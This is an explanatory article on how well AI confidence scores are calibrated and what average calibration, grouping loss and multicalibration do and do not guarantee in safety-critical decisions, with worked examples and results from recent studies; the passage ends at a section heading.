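# Average calibration and worst-case guarantees for AI confidence in safety-critical uses

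## Calibrated confidence and how it is used to decide

A confidence score is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a system assigns to its answer being correct. A program that reads retinal scans may label a scan "diseased" with a score of 0.8, and a chatbot may answer a question about drug doses and say it is 95% sure. People and other programs use these scores to decide whether to act on answers they cannot check on the spot. In many uses, a mistake wastes a little time or money, but in safety-critical uses such as diagnosis, driving or industrial control, a single confident mistake can cause irreversible harm. Anyone who relies on the score therefore needs to know exactly what it guarantees.

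### Calibration

The usual requirement is calibration. A system is calibrated if, among the answers that receive score s, a fraction s are correct:

P(correct | score = s) = s, for every score s that the system gives.

A system is overconfident when its accuracy is below its confidence score and underconfident when its accuracy is above it. Calibration can be defined this way for any predicted event. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, an ICLR Blogposts essay published through a machine-learning conference, uses the example of rain, which over a long run should fall on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) uses the retinal scans, where eight in ten of the images with an 80% predicted chance of disease should show disease. For a confidence score, the event is that the system's answer is correct.

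The formula conditions on the score and leaves the individual input out. Written in full,

P(correct | score = s) = Σₓ P(correct | input x) · P(input x | score = s),

which is an average over every input x that happens to receive the score. A score of 0.8 is calibrated if each of those inputs has an 80% chance of a right answer. It is equally calibrated if the system always succeeds on four-fifths of them and always fails on the rest, a hidden difference that specialists call grouping loss.

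### Measuring it on ten answers

Suppose a system has answered ten questions, five with a score of 0.9 and five with a score of 0.4, and someone has marked the answers.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Correct (1) or wrong (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
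| Squared error | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers at each score against the score itself, so a calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. These ten answers give two points. Four of the five answers scored 0.9 are correct, which puts that point below the diagonal and indicates overconfidence. The point for 0.4 is above the diagonal because three of its five answers are correct, which indicates underconfidence.

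Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. One sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap between mean score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin) · |accuracy in bin − mean score in bin| = 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.15.

The ECE depends on how the answers are binned. With all ten answers in a single bin, the mean score is 0.65, the accuracy is 0.7, and the ECE drops to 0.05, because the overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel. The size of this effect varies on real data. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) found that other ways of binning moved its figures by at most 0.005, while in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026), a change of binning reversed the order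 of two closely matched models. Small samples also add noise. A system whose 0.9 scores were perfectly calibrated would still get at least one of five answers wrong about 41% of the time, so the gap of 0.1 in the table is very weak evidence of miscalibration.

The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome. Here it is 2.25 / 10 = 0.225, and lower is better. A system that gave 0.5 to every answer would get 0.25. The Brier score also rewards a system for reporting its true chance of being correct. If that chance is q and the system reports p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest at p = q.

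A low ECE is easier to achieve. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its score doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. The Brier score reflects that weakness. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses Murphy's standard decomposition, in which the Brier score equals a calibration error, minus a term for discrimination (how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones), plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. For the ten answers, this gives 0.025 − 0.010 + 0.210 = 0.225. Nearly all of this Brier score comes from the system being wrong three times in ten.

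### Where a language model's score comes from

Engineers obtain a score from a large language model in four main ways:

- Token probabilities: the model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes, and software combines these into one number for the answer.
- Stated confidence: the prompt asks for a probability along with the answer, and the model writes one down.
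- Agreement among samples: software puts the same question to the model several times and measures how far the answers agree.
- Probes of internal states: a small classifier, trained on marked answers, reads the activations inside the network and estimates whether the answer is correct.

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods, of which ten use token probabilities and thirteen use agreement. Sixteen of the 27 need access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models often lack. None of the 19 language models that Ibrahim and Zaki reached through online services returned usable token probabilities. Such limits are why so much recent testing concerns stated confidence. Earlier work surveyed in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a network's internal states can contain signs of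 an error that the text does not show, which makes probes attractive.

A model's measured confidence depends on the prompt as well as on the source of the score. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when measuring its token probability. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the mean score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Scores after the bare question were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, while scores after the original prompt were overconfident in all 20. Calibration is therefore a property of the whole procedure, including the prompt, and a model that passes a calibration test under one prompt may fail it under another.

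### The threshold rule

To use confidence scores in decisions, the operator sets a threshold τ and accepts every answer that scores at least τ. A person or a stronger model reviews the others. The operator can also set a second, lower threshold, below which the system withholds its answer.

The threshold τ should depend on the losses from errors and reviews. Let L be the loss from a wrong answer that slips through and r the loss from a review, and suppose that review catches every error. Accepting an answer with calibrated score s then has an expected loss of (1 − s)L, which is no worse than reviewing it when s ≥ 1 − r/L, so τ = 1 − r/L. If L is twenty times r, τ is 0.95. If L is ten thousand times r, τ is 0.9999, and the operator has to know that answers scored 0.9999 fail only once in ten thousand. The formula does not depend on the mix of incoming questions, so with a calibrated score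 the operator can set the threshold before seeing any data, as ICLR Blogposts note for a similar rule.

A threshold of τ = 0.9 should make at least 90% of accepted answers correct if the scores are calibrated, but it may not if they are miscalibrated. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho applied this threshold to medical questions, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities over a fixed list of options and writes no text. On 1,373 examination questions, GPT-6 Sol's scores at its medium reasoning setting cleared the threshold 93.2% of the time, but only 85.9% of those answers were correct. Its answers with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 were correct only 41.1% of the time. Jev's scores cleared the threshold on 52.9% of the same questions, and 93.4% of those answers were correct, which is above the 90% target. On the study's 915 diagnostic cases,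 however, only 75.9% of Jev's accepted answers were correct.

The reviewer can be another model. In Ibrahim and Zaki's tests on labelling social-science texts, Jev's label stood if its score reached 0.8, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled the rest. On the median task, this combination was correct 67.4% of the time, against 67.8% for Gemini alone, at 56% of the cost. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) instead had each model in a chain pass on a fixed share of its answers, starting with the least confident. They did this because models spread their scores so differently that a single threshold would pass on very different shares. Such a rule needs only the order of the scores. It controls how much work goes to review but does not show how many errors remain among the accepted answers.

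### Average loss without an answer key

Supplying such a figure is the main practical use of calibration. A calibrated score lets an operator estimate how well the system is doing on new inputs before anyone has marked the answers. The derivation in ICLR Blogposts is short. Let an answer cost A if it is correct and B if it is wrong, and group the inputs by score. Within the group that shares score s, calibration guarantees that a fraction s of the answers are correct, so the average loss there is sA + (1 − s)B. Weighting each group by its size gives the overall average, and since every input comes with its score, the operator can compute the same quantity directly from N unmarked inputs:

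average loss ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ [sᵢA + (1 − sᵢ)B].

With A = 0 and B = 1, the loss is the error rate and the estimated accuracy is the mean score. If an image classifier gives a score of 0.6 to half of its inputs and 0.4 to the other half, its accuracy should be 50%. In the essay's longer example, a bank uses predicted chances of default to pick a cut-off for loans. If the predictions are calibrated, the bank can find a nearly optimal cut-off without waiting to see who defaults. It lends too little if the predictions overstate the risk and too much if they understate it.

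The estimate can be far off. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open problems in geometric analysis that it rated at least 50% likely to solve, and then attempt them. After an audit, 87 problems remained. The formula predicts 53.67 solutions, the sum of the stated probabilities, but the model solved 9.

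Someone must therefore first check calibration against answers already marked right or wrong, and the result holds only while new inputs resemble the old ones. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco that then encounters snow in Boston.

### How well calibrated current models are

Tests from 2026 found some models close to calibrated on some material and large calibration errors elsewhere. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and measured an ECE of 0.069 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.344 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human volunteer with a minute per question and internet access scored 0.053. In Ibrahim and Zaki's larger comparison, the median ECE over 15 labelling tasks ranged from 0.066 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.073 for Claude Fable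 5.1 to 0.233 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.333 for the smaller Luna model. The newer GPT-6 Sol was overconfident on each of the medical question sets, by 8.4 to 16.0 percentage points, and Liu and colleagues found that the GPT-6 models were also overconfident when judging other models' errors.

A calibration figure describes a model on a particular set of questions, so a buyer cannot assume it will hold on a different set. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to tell AI-generated portraits from real ones, its mean stated confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). That figure compares two overall averages, so it can hide opposite errors at different score levels, as in the ten answers above. On the open mathematical problems, the Ultra version was overconfident by 51 points.

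Developers rarely publish any calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families. They also argue that the later stages of training tend to damage calibration while accuracy improves, partly because most benchmarks reward guessing by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

### Over which cases does a guarantee hold?

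Calibration is a guarantee about an average, and a stronger guarantee has to hold over something narrower or harsher. For any guarantee about confidence, then, one can ask which cases it averages over and what it assumes about them. The main possibilities are these:

- on average over inputs, so that among all the answers with score s a fraction s are correct (standard conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers, also promises only an average: the set contains the right answer in a chosen share of cases);
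- within groups, so that the same holds separately for, say, each hospital or each age band of patients;
- for each input, so that the stated probability is right for this patient and this scan;
- for inputs that an opponent picks, so that the score stays reliable when someone alters the input, within stated limits, to make the system fail;
- for the worst outcomes, so that the limit applies to the costliest cases, for example the worst 5%, and a good average elsewhere cannot make up for them.

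## Confident errors that average calibration can hide

Calibration determines how many of the answers at a given score are wrong, but not which ones. An operator who accepts a million answers scored 0.99 from a calibrated system should expect about 10,000 errors, and all of them could concern the same rare disease.

### How high the error rate in a subset can be

Take all the answers that share a score p, and pick out any subset that makes up a fraction d of them. Let e be the error rate inside the subset and f the error rate among the remaining answers. Calibration requires the weighted average of the two to equal 1 − p:

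d · e + (1 − d) · f = 1 − p.

Since f cannot be negative, d · e is at most 1 − p. An error rate cannot exceed 1 either, so

e ≤ min(1, (1 − p)/d).

Calibration alone gives no tighter limit, because some calibrated systems reach this one. If d is at least 1 − p, a system can make all its errors inside the subset, which gives e = (1 − p)/d. If d is smaller than 1 − p, it can get every answer in the subset wrong and spread the remaining errors over the other answers. In both cases, its accuracy at score p is p. The table gives the highest error rate that calibration permits.

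| Subset's share of the answers at that score | Score 0.9 | Score 0.99 | Score 0.999 | Score 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

If a calibrated system gives a set of answers a confidence score of 0.99, one in a hundred of them can belong to a kind of case on which the system is always wrong. An operator who relies on calibration alone to keep the error rate at or below ε in every subset that makes up a share d of the answers has to accept only scores of at least 1 − εd. For example, keeping the error rate to 1% for a kind of patient who accounts for one case in a thousand requires a score of at least 0.99999.

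The share d can also change after testing. Suppose all the errors among answers with 0.99 confidence come from one kind of input, which accounts for 1% of those answers. If that share grows to 10%, accuracy at the same confidence drops from 99% to 90%. An epidemic could cause such a change, as could an opponent who finds the weakness and deliberately sends such inputs.

### When the errors fall on the costly cases

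The estimate of average loss in the previous section charged the same amount for every error. In practice a wrong answer about a drug dose can cost far more than a wrong answer about visiting hours. Let C be the loss that a wrong answer to a particular query would cause, and let W be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Accepting an answer with score s then has an expected loss equal to the mean of C · W, and the mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance:

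E[C · W | s] = (1 − s) · E[C | s] + Cov(C, W | s).

The covariance is positive when errors are more common on queries where they would do more harm. Calibration gives the factor 1 − s but no information about the covariance.

Suppose a wrong answer causes a loss of 1,000 on 1% of queries and 1 on the rest, and every answer has a calibrated score of 0.99. The mean loss from an error is 0.01 · 1,000 + 0.99 · 1 = 10.99.

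| Where the errors fall | (1 − s) · mean cost | Covariance | Expected cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of cost | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| All on the costly queries | 0.11 | 9.89 | 10 |
| All on the cheap queries | 0.11 | −0.10 | 0.01 |

The expected cost varies by a factor of a thousand, while the reliability diagram stays the same and the ECE stays at zero.

If a review costs 0.2 and the operator uses the mean cost of an error, the threshold rule τ = 1 − r/L gives a threshold of about 0.982, so all the system's answers go out without review. If the errors all fall on the costly queries, the operator loses 10 per query to save 0.2. An operator who can recognise the costly queries beforehand can do much better by giving them their own threshold of 0.9998. All of them then go to review, at an extra cost of only 0.002 per query overall.

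A separate threshold for high-stakes queries works only if those queries can be identified in advance. A question about a lethal drug is easy to spot, but a question about a headache may look routine even when the cause is a bleed in the brain. The scores must also be calibrated on the high-stakes queries alone, which is the kind of guarantee multicalibration provides.

### Calibration and discrimination

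The operator in this example would be much better off with a score that discriminated better, meaning one that was lower on wrong answers. ICLR Blogposts show how much discrimination and calibration can differ by comparing four ways of scoring the confidence of an image classifier that is right on half of its images. The table adds the ECE and a common measure of discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

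| Scores for the two halves of the images | Accuracy in each half | ECE | Chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 60% and 40% | 0 | 0.6 | 60% at a threshold of 0.5 |
| 0.5 for every image | 50% overall | 0 | 0.5 | 50%, since all scores tie |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.8 | 80% at a threshold of 0.5 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 80% and 20% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 80% at a threshold of 0.8 |

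The overconfident scores of 0.9 and 0.7 pick out good answers just as well as the calibrated 0.8 and 0.2, but they can't be taken at face value. They average 0.8, so an operator who wanted 80% accuracy and trusted them would accept every answer and get 50%. With enough marked answers, the operator could find the right threshold by trial and error, and the essay concludes that calibration is then unnecessary. That is true for average accuracy if the marked answers resemble future ones.

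A calibrated score with good discrimination can still hide a subset of confident errors. One in five answers scored 0.8 is wrong, and all the wrong ones may be of one kind. Only a score that equals the true chance of success for each input rules this out. The essay explains that nobody tests for this directly because even checking a rain forecast for a single day would require rewinding time and replaying the day over and over.

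### What rescaling a score can repair

Engineers usually repair a miscalibrated score by fitting a function to marked answers, so that, for example, every 0.9 becomes 0.8. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, work out how much such a repair can achieve. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let P be the original score. Let q(P) be the actual accuracy among answers with that score, and τ(P) the rescaled score. Finally, let Z stand for everything observable about the prompt and the answer, and m(Z) for the chance that the answer is correct given all of it. The mean squared error of the rescaled score, which is its Brier score, splits into three parts:

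E[(Y − τ(P))²] = E[Var(Y | Z)] + E[Var(m(Z) | P)] + E[(τ(P) − q(P))²].

- Outcome noise, E[Var(Y | Z)], is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who used all the information in Z.
- Grouping loss, E[Var(m(Z) | P)], is the spread in the true chance of success among answers that share a score.
- Mapping error, E[(τ(P) − q(P))²], is the squared gap between the number reported and the accuracy of the answers that receive it.

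In the paper's example, a model gives every answer a score of 0.9. It is right 80% of the time, and in the other 20% it systematically confuses minutes with hours. Its mean squared error is 0.8 · 0.1² + 0.2 · 0.9² = 0.17. Rescaling 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the error to 0.8 · 0.2² + 0.2 · 0.8² = 0.16 and the ECE to zero. The 0.01 reduction is the mapping error, (0.9 − 0.8)². If Z identifies the questions that require converting between minutes and hours, there is no outcome noise, and the remaining 0.16 is all grouping loss. A check for those questions could eliminate this loss by scoring them 0 and the others 1.

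Rescaling cannot separate answers that have the same score, because the function τ takes only the score as input. Two answers scored 0.9 get the same rescaled score, however different their true chances of being correct. The expressions for outcome noise and grouping loss also do not contain τ. A strictly increasing function keeps the answers in the same order, so discrimination does not change. A function that maps several scores to one can hide differences that the original scores showed.

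For the ten answers in the previous section, the calibration error of 0.025 is the mapping error, which the right rescaling would remove. The other 0.200 of their Brier score combines outcome noise and grouping loss. Separating these two requires more information about the inputs than the scores and marks provide.

Language models do contain such information. Dey and colleagues tested four small open models on 3,270 yes-or-no questions, using a predictor that read each model's internal states as well as its answer probabilities. They then fitted an order-preserving function of the original score to the predictor's predictions. The predictor's own Brier score was 0.012 to 0.017 lower than that function's. On a set of science questions, they could establish such an advantage for only one of the four models.

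They also propose an audit for errors that remain after rescaling. In the minutes-and-hours example, the difference between the outcome and the rescaled score averages zero overall but −0.8 on the conversion questions. A test that uses only the score misses this error, but a test that also uses features marking those questions can detect it. However, someone has to choose the features, and a clean result does not show that the hidden errors are small.

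Rescaling confidence scores can also change the decisions that depend on them. In one test on mathematics problems, reviewing an answer was counted as a tenth as bad as accepting a wrong one, so the threshold for accepting an answer was a score of 0.9. Rescaling lowered one model's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of answers accepted fell from 73.0% to zero.

### Why errors gather on rare inputs

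Training mainly rewards a model for fitting common cases, since they account for most of the loss, so the model can be badly wrong about a rare kind of input with little penalty. An ICLR Blogposts essay quotes an example from the research literature in which a dark-skinned patient has a 40% chance of cancer, but a model that has seen few such patients is 98% confident that there is none. The essay objects that the example confuses calibration, which describes averages, with the treatment of one individual. That is correct by definition, but it also means that calibration offers this patient no protection.

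The marked answers used to check calibration can also miss rare kinds of input. If a kind of input makes up one case in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing none of it. Even in a very large sample, failing on every input of that kind can raise the ECE by at most 0.001, which is less than the change a different choice of bins can cause. Rare cases also have little influence on rescaling functions, because engineers fit these functions to data made up mostly of common cases.

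In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a calibrated model fresh from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, must generate false statements about arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Arbitrary facts are those a model cannot work out from any rule, such as what a named person had for lunch last Tuesday. The share that appear once estimates how often the next true fact will be new, and a model that gives new facts their due probability cannot distinguish them from the far more numerous falsehoods that look just like them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to prompts and to answers of "I don't know". In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, the model should be expected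 to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Calibration in the theorem concerns how often a model generates statements, so the result does not imply that the false ones would carry high confidence scores. It also gives no reason to expect errors on arithmetic or on facts that the training data repeat often. Later training can lower the error rate while worsening this kind of calibration, and *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes an intervention that does so deliberately.

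### Repeated failures on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Every model answered every prompt six times, without tools.

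The study compares accuracy on a single try with a stricter measure, the chance that all 16 answers to a family of prompts, four per prompt, are correct. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. The table also shows what each model would score on the strict measure if its answers failed independently at its average rate.

| Model | Single try | At least one of four tries correct | All four tries correct | All 16 answers to a family correct | All 16, if errors were independent |
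|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |

All four models did far better on the strict measure than they would have if their errors were independent, because their failures were concentrated on particular prompts. This is clearest for GPT-6.2 Astra, where four tries at a prompt, on average, all failed 2.1% of the time and gave a mix of right and wrong answers only 0.4% of the time. If it had given every answer a confidence score of 0.978, it would have been perfectly calibrated on this test but almost always wrong on about 2% of prompts. Kelly and colleagues collected no confidence scores, so their study doesn't show how confident the models were when they made these errors. Across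 all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from prompts that it failed only sometimes.

An operator could anticipate some of these failures. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, so a system could send questions about images to review more often. But models often answered close variants of a failed prompt correctly. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had only one prompt that failed. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 tries, and failed the other three prompts 11 times in total. A group defined by topic or type of task would mix that variant with similar prompts that are easy. The shared failures also weaken the case for using a second model as the reviewer,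 since the threshold rule assumed that review catches every error.

These percentages do not estimate error rates in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model in an earlier panel had failed it, and they dropped questions that fewer than three out of four people could solve. On the original questions that remained, 90.8% of people's individual answers were correct.

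The study's closest measure of confidence is whether a wrong answer expressed doubt or offered an alternative. According to an AI judge, this happened on 39% of the failed prompts for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second judge gave lower figures in the same order. Kelly and colleagues did not label the correct answers this way, so nobody can tell whether the models expressed doubt more often when they were wrong.

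### Confident errors that stay put

In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) tested whether confident wrong answers are less stable than correct ones when the input is changed slightly, and found no clear difference. Such a difference could have helped catch confident errors. He began with 532 yes-or-no factual questions and asked an older model, GPT-4.1 mini, to answer each one and state its chance of being correct. It was right 63.9% of the time. On 21.1% of the questions, or about 58% of its errors, it was wrong with a stated confidence of at least 0.8.

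Okutomi then took 40 questions that the model had answered confidently and correctly, and 40 it had answered confidently but wrongly. He ran them through three open models, added small random noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the network, and measured how far the internal state moved. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average movement at the final layer was 16.82 for the correct group and 17.11 for the wrong group. The gaps in the other two models were equally small, and chance could explain all three. A smaller check with reworded questions gave the same result.

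The test is indirect because it groups questions by GPT-4.1 mini's errors but takes its measurements from other, open models. Okutomi could not inspect GPT-4.1 mini's internals, and he did not regroup the questions by the open models' own errors. His result therefore does not show whether a model's own confident errors are fragile, but it does give reason to doubt that surviving small disturbances means an answer is right.

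Allowing the model to abstain helped more. With this option and a prompt to check its reasoning critically, GPT-4.1 mini made confident errors on 6.4% of all questions, down from 21.1%. But it answered only 57.1% of the questions, and its accuracy on those was 67.4%, hardly better than before.

### Guessing instead of declining

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the commercial testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests how often models decline to answer when they lack an answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the original version with 6,000 questions on 42 topics and designed it to penalise guessing. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals.

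The rate varies widely between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. On the current version, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%.

A low hallucination rate does not by itself mean few wrong answers, because the denominator leaves out the questions a model gets right. A model with 90% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate answers 5% of all questions wrongly, while a model with 40% accuracy and a 10% hallucination rate answers 6% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, at 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description suggests, Fable answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, so its hallucination rate would be about 57%.

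The benchmark records whether a model answered and whether the answer was right, but it doesn't record a confidence score. It counts a wrong answer the same whether the model would have given it a score of 0.55 or 0.99, although only an answer with the higher score would pass a strict threshold.

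## Calibration within groups

If errors can gather in one kind of case, the obvious remedy is to require calibration within that kind of case as well as overall. A group here is any set of inputs that a rule can pick out before anyone marks the answers, such as questions about medicine or scans from one hospital. A score is calibrated on a group g if

P(correct | score = s, input in g) = s, for every score s that the system gives in g.

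Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, give the example of a language model that answers questions about US state capitals and supplies citations for theorems in functional analysis. Its confidence scores can be calibrated overall even if they are too low for the capitals and too high for the citations. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) examined eight model families in more than 100 languages and found that calibration also differs systematically between English and the other languages.

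### From one group to many

If the groups don't overlap, an engineer can calibrate each one separately, but most useful groups do overlap. A question can be about medicine, about a child and in Swahili, so changing the scores for one of these groups changes some of the scores in the others. Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated, up to a small error, on every group in a chosen collection at once.

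*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea to prevent discrimination. If a community repays loans less often than average and a bank gives every member the community's average chance of repayment, the predictions are perfectly calibrated on the community but hurt the members who are likely to repay. To protect those members, the collection of groups has to include them as a group of their own. The same argument applies to ever smaller groups, down to single individuals. Each prediction would then have to equal that person's true chance of repayment, which no small sample of past cases can establish.

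The paper therefore limits the collection in two ways. Each group must make up at least some minimum share of the population, so that a sample contains enough of its members. A computation of limited complexity, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree, must also be able to tell from a person's data whether they belong to the group. This second limit is needed because, once the outcomes are known, an auditor can always assemble a group that did better than predicted, whose members may simply have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues hold the learner responsible for all the groups it could have identified from the data, and no others. "The inputs on which this system fails" therefore counts as a group only if some fairly simple rule describes those inputs.

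### The patching algorithm

The standard algorithm starts from an existing score and corrects it piece by piece. For each group and each score level v, it finds the actual accuracy u of the answers in that group with that score. It then picks the combination with the largest value of

(share of all inputs) · (v − u)²,

changes v to u for those inputs, and repeats. It stops when the mean squared calibration error in every group is at most α divided by the group's share of all inputs, where α is a tolerance that the engineer chooses.

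*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example with three inputs, which can be thought of as three equally common questions, A, B and C. The system always answers A correctly and always gets B and C wrong, but its scores are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2 respectively. One group contains A and C, and the other contains only B. The table uses α = 0.05, which is stricter than the tolerance in the paper.

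| Step | Correction | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.497 |
| 1 | B: 0.9 becomes 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.227 |
| 2 | A and C: 0.2 becomes 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.167 |

The algorithm corrects B first because that patch reduces the Brier score by 1/3 · 0.9² = 0.27, while the patch for A and C reduces it by 2/3 · 0.3² = 0.06. After the second step the score is exactly calibrated on both groups, but there is still grouping loss within the group containing A and C, because the system is always right on A and always wrong on C. If the engineer adds A as a third group, the second patch raises A's score from 0.2 to 1. The algorithm then stops with scores of 1 on A, 0 on B and 0.2 on C, because the remaining error on C is within the tolerance. The final Brier score is 0.013.

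The process has to end because each patch lowers the Brier score by exactly the patch's value. The Brier score can't go below zero, and as long as some group exceeds its tolerance, some patch has at least a certain minimum value. For a version that rounds the scores to a grid, Detommaso and colleagues give a limit of 4/α² rounds, or 40,000 for α = 0.01. Because patching lowers the Brier score, it also makes the confidence score more accurate, at least on the data used to fit it. But Fedorova and colleagues construct a case in which adding a group makes the final score worse, because the most valuable patch at one step merges inputs that the algorithm would otherwise have kept apart.

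### Weak protection for rare groups

Dividing α by the group's share makes the guarantee weaker for rarer groups. The next table shows what α = 0.0001 allows.

| Group's share of inputs | Allowed mean squared error | Allowed root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1 (no limit at all) |

For a disease that accounts for 0.1% of cases, a system could give every answer a score of 0.99, get nearly a third of them wrong, and still count as multicalibrated. Reducing the allowed error for that disease to 0.01 would require an α of 0.0000001. Readers therefore need to know α and the share of the smallest group that matters to interpret a claim that a system is "multicalibrated". The original definition by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues applies the same tolerance to every group it covers, but it excludes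 groups below a minimum share and requires more data as that minimum falls.

### How much data it takes

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) established that multicalibration needs about 1/e³ labeled examples, where e is the permitted error. Plain calibration needs about 1/e². At e = 0.01, that is a million examples compared with ten thousand. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they indicate the scale but not the exact number needed. By the paper's conversion, the guarantee for the original algorithm required about 1/e⁷ examples.

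Plain calibration takes only about 1/e² examples, because a constant score equal to the overall accuracy is enough, and that many examples can estimate the accuracy to within e. The proof for multicalibration constructs groups for which a constant score is not enough. It uses about 1/e different inputs, and any score that is calibrated on all the groups must be close to the true chance of success on most of those inputs. Each input needs about 1/e² examples, so the total is about 1/e³.

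The result holds when the number of groups may grow as some fixed power of 1/e. If the number of groups stays fixed, 1/e² examples are enough again, because k groups have at most 2ᵏ combinations of membership and one can estimate the accuracy for each combination. But 2ᵏ grows quickly. Ten groups allow up to 1,024 combinations, so at e = 0.01 this method can need about ten million examples.

The error e in these results is also weighted by group size, as the group's ECE multiplied by its share of the inputs, so at e = 0.01 a group with 1% of the inputs has no protection. For a single group known to be dangerous, collecting marked answers from that group is far more efficient. About ten thousand would measure its accuracy to within 0.01. If the group makes up 0.1% of inputs and its members can't be sought out, finding that many takes about ten million random inputs.

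Predicting the size of rare losses takes even more data. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that predicts both a high quantile of the loss and the average loss beyond it. Such a system needs about 1/e⁴ examples, or 100 million at e = 0.01.

### Tests on language models

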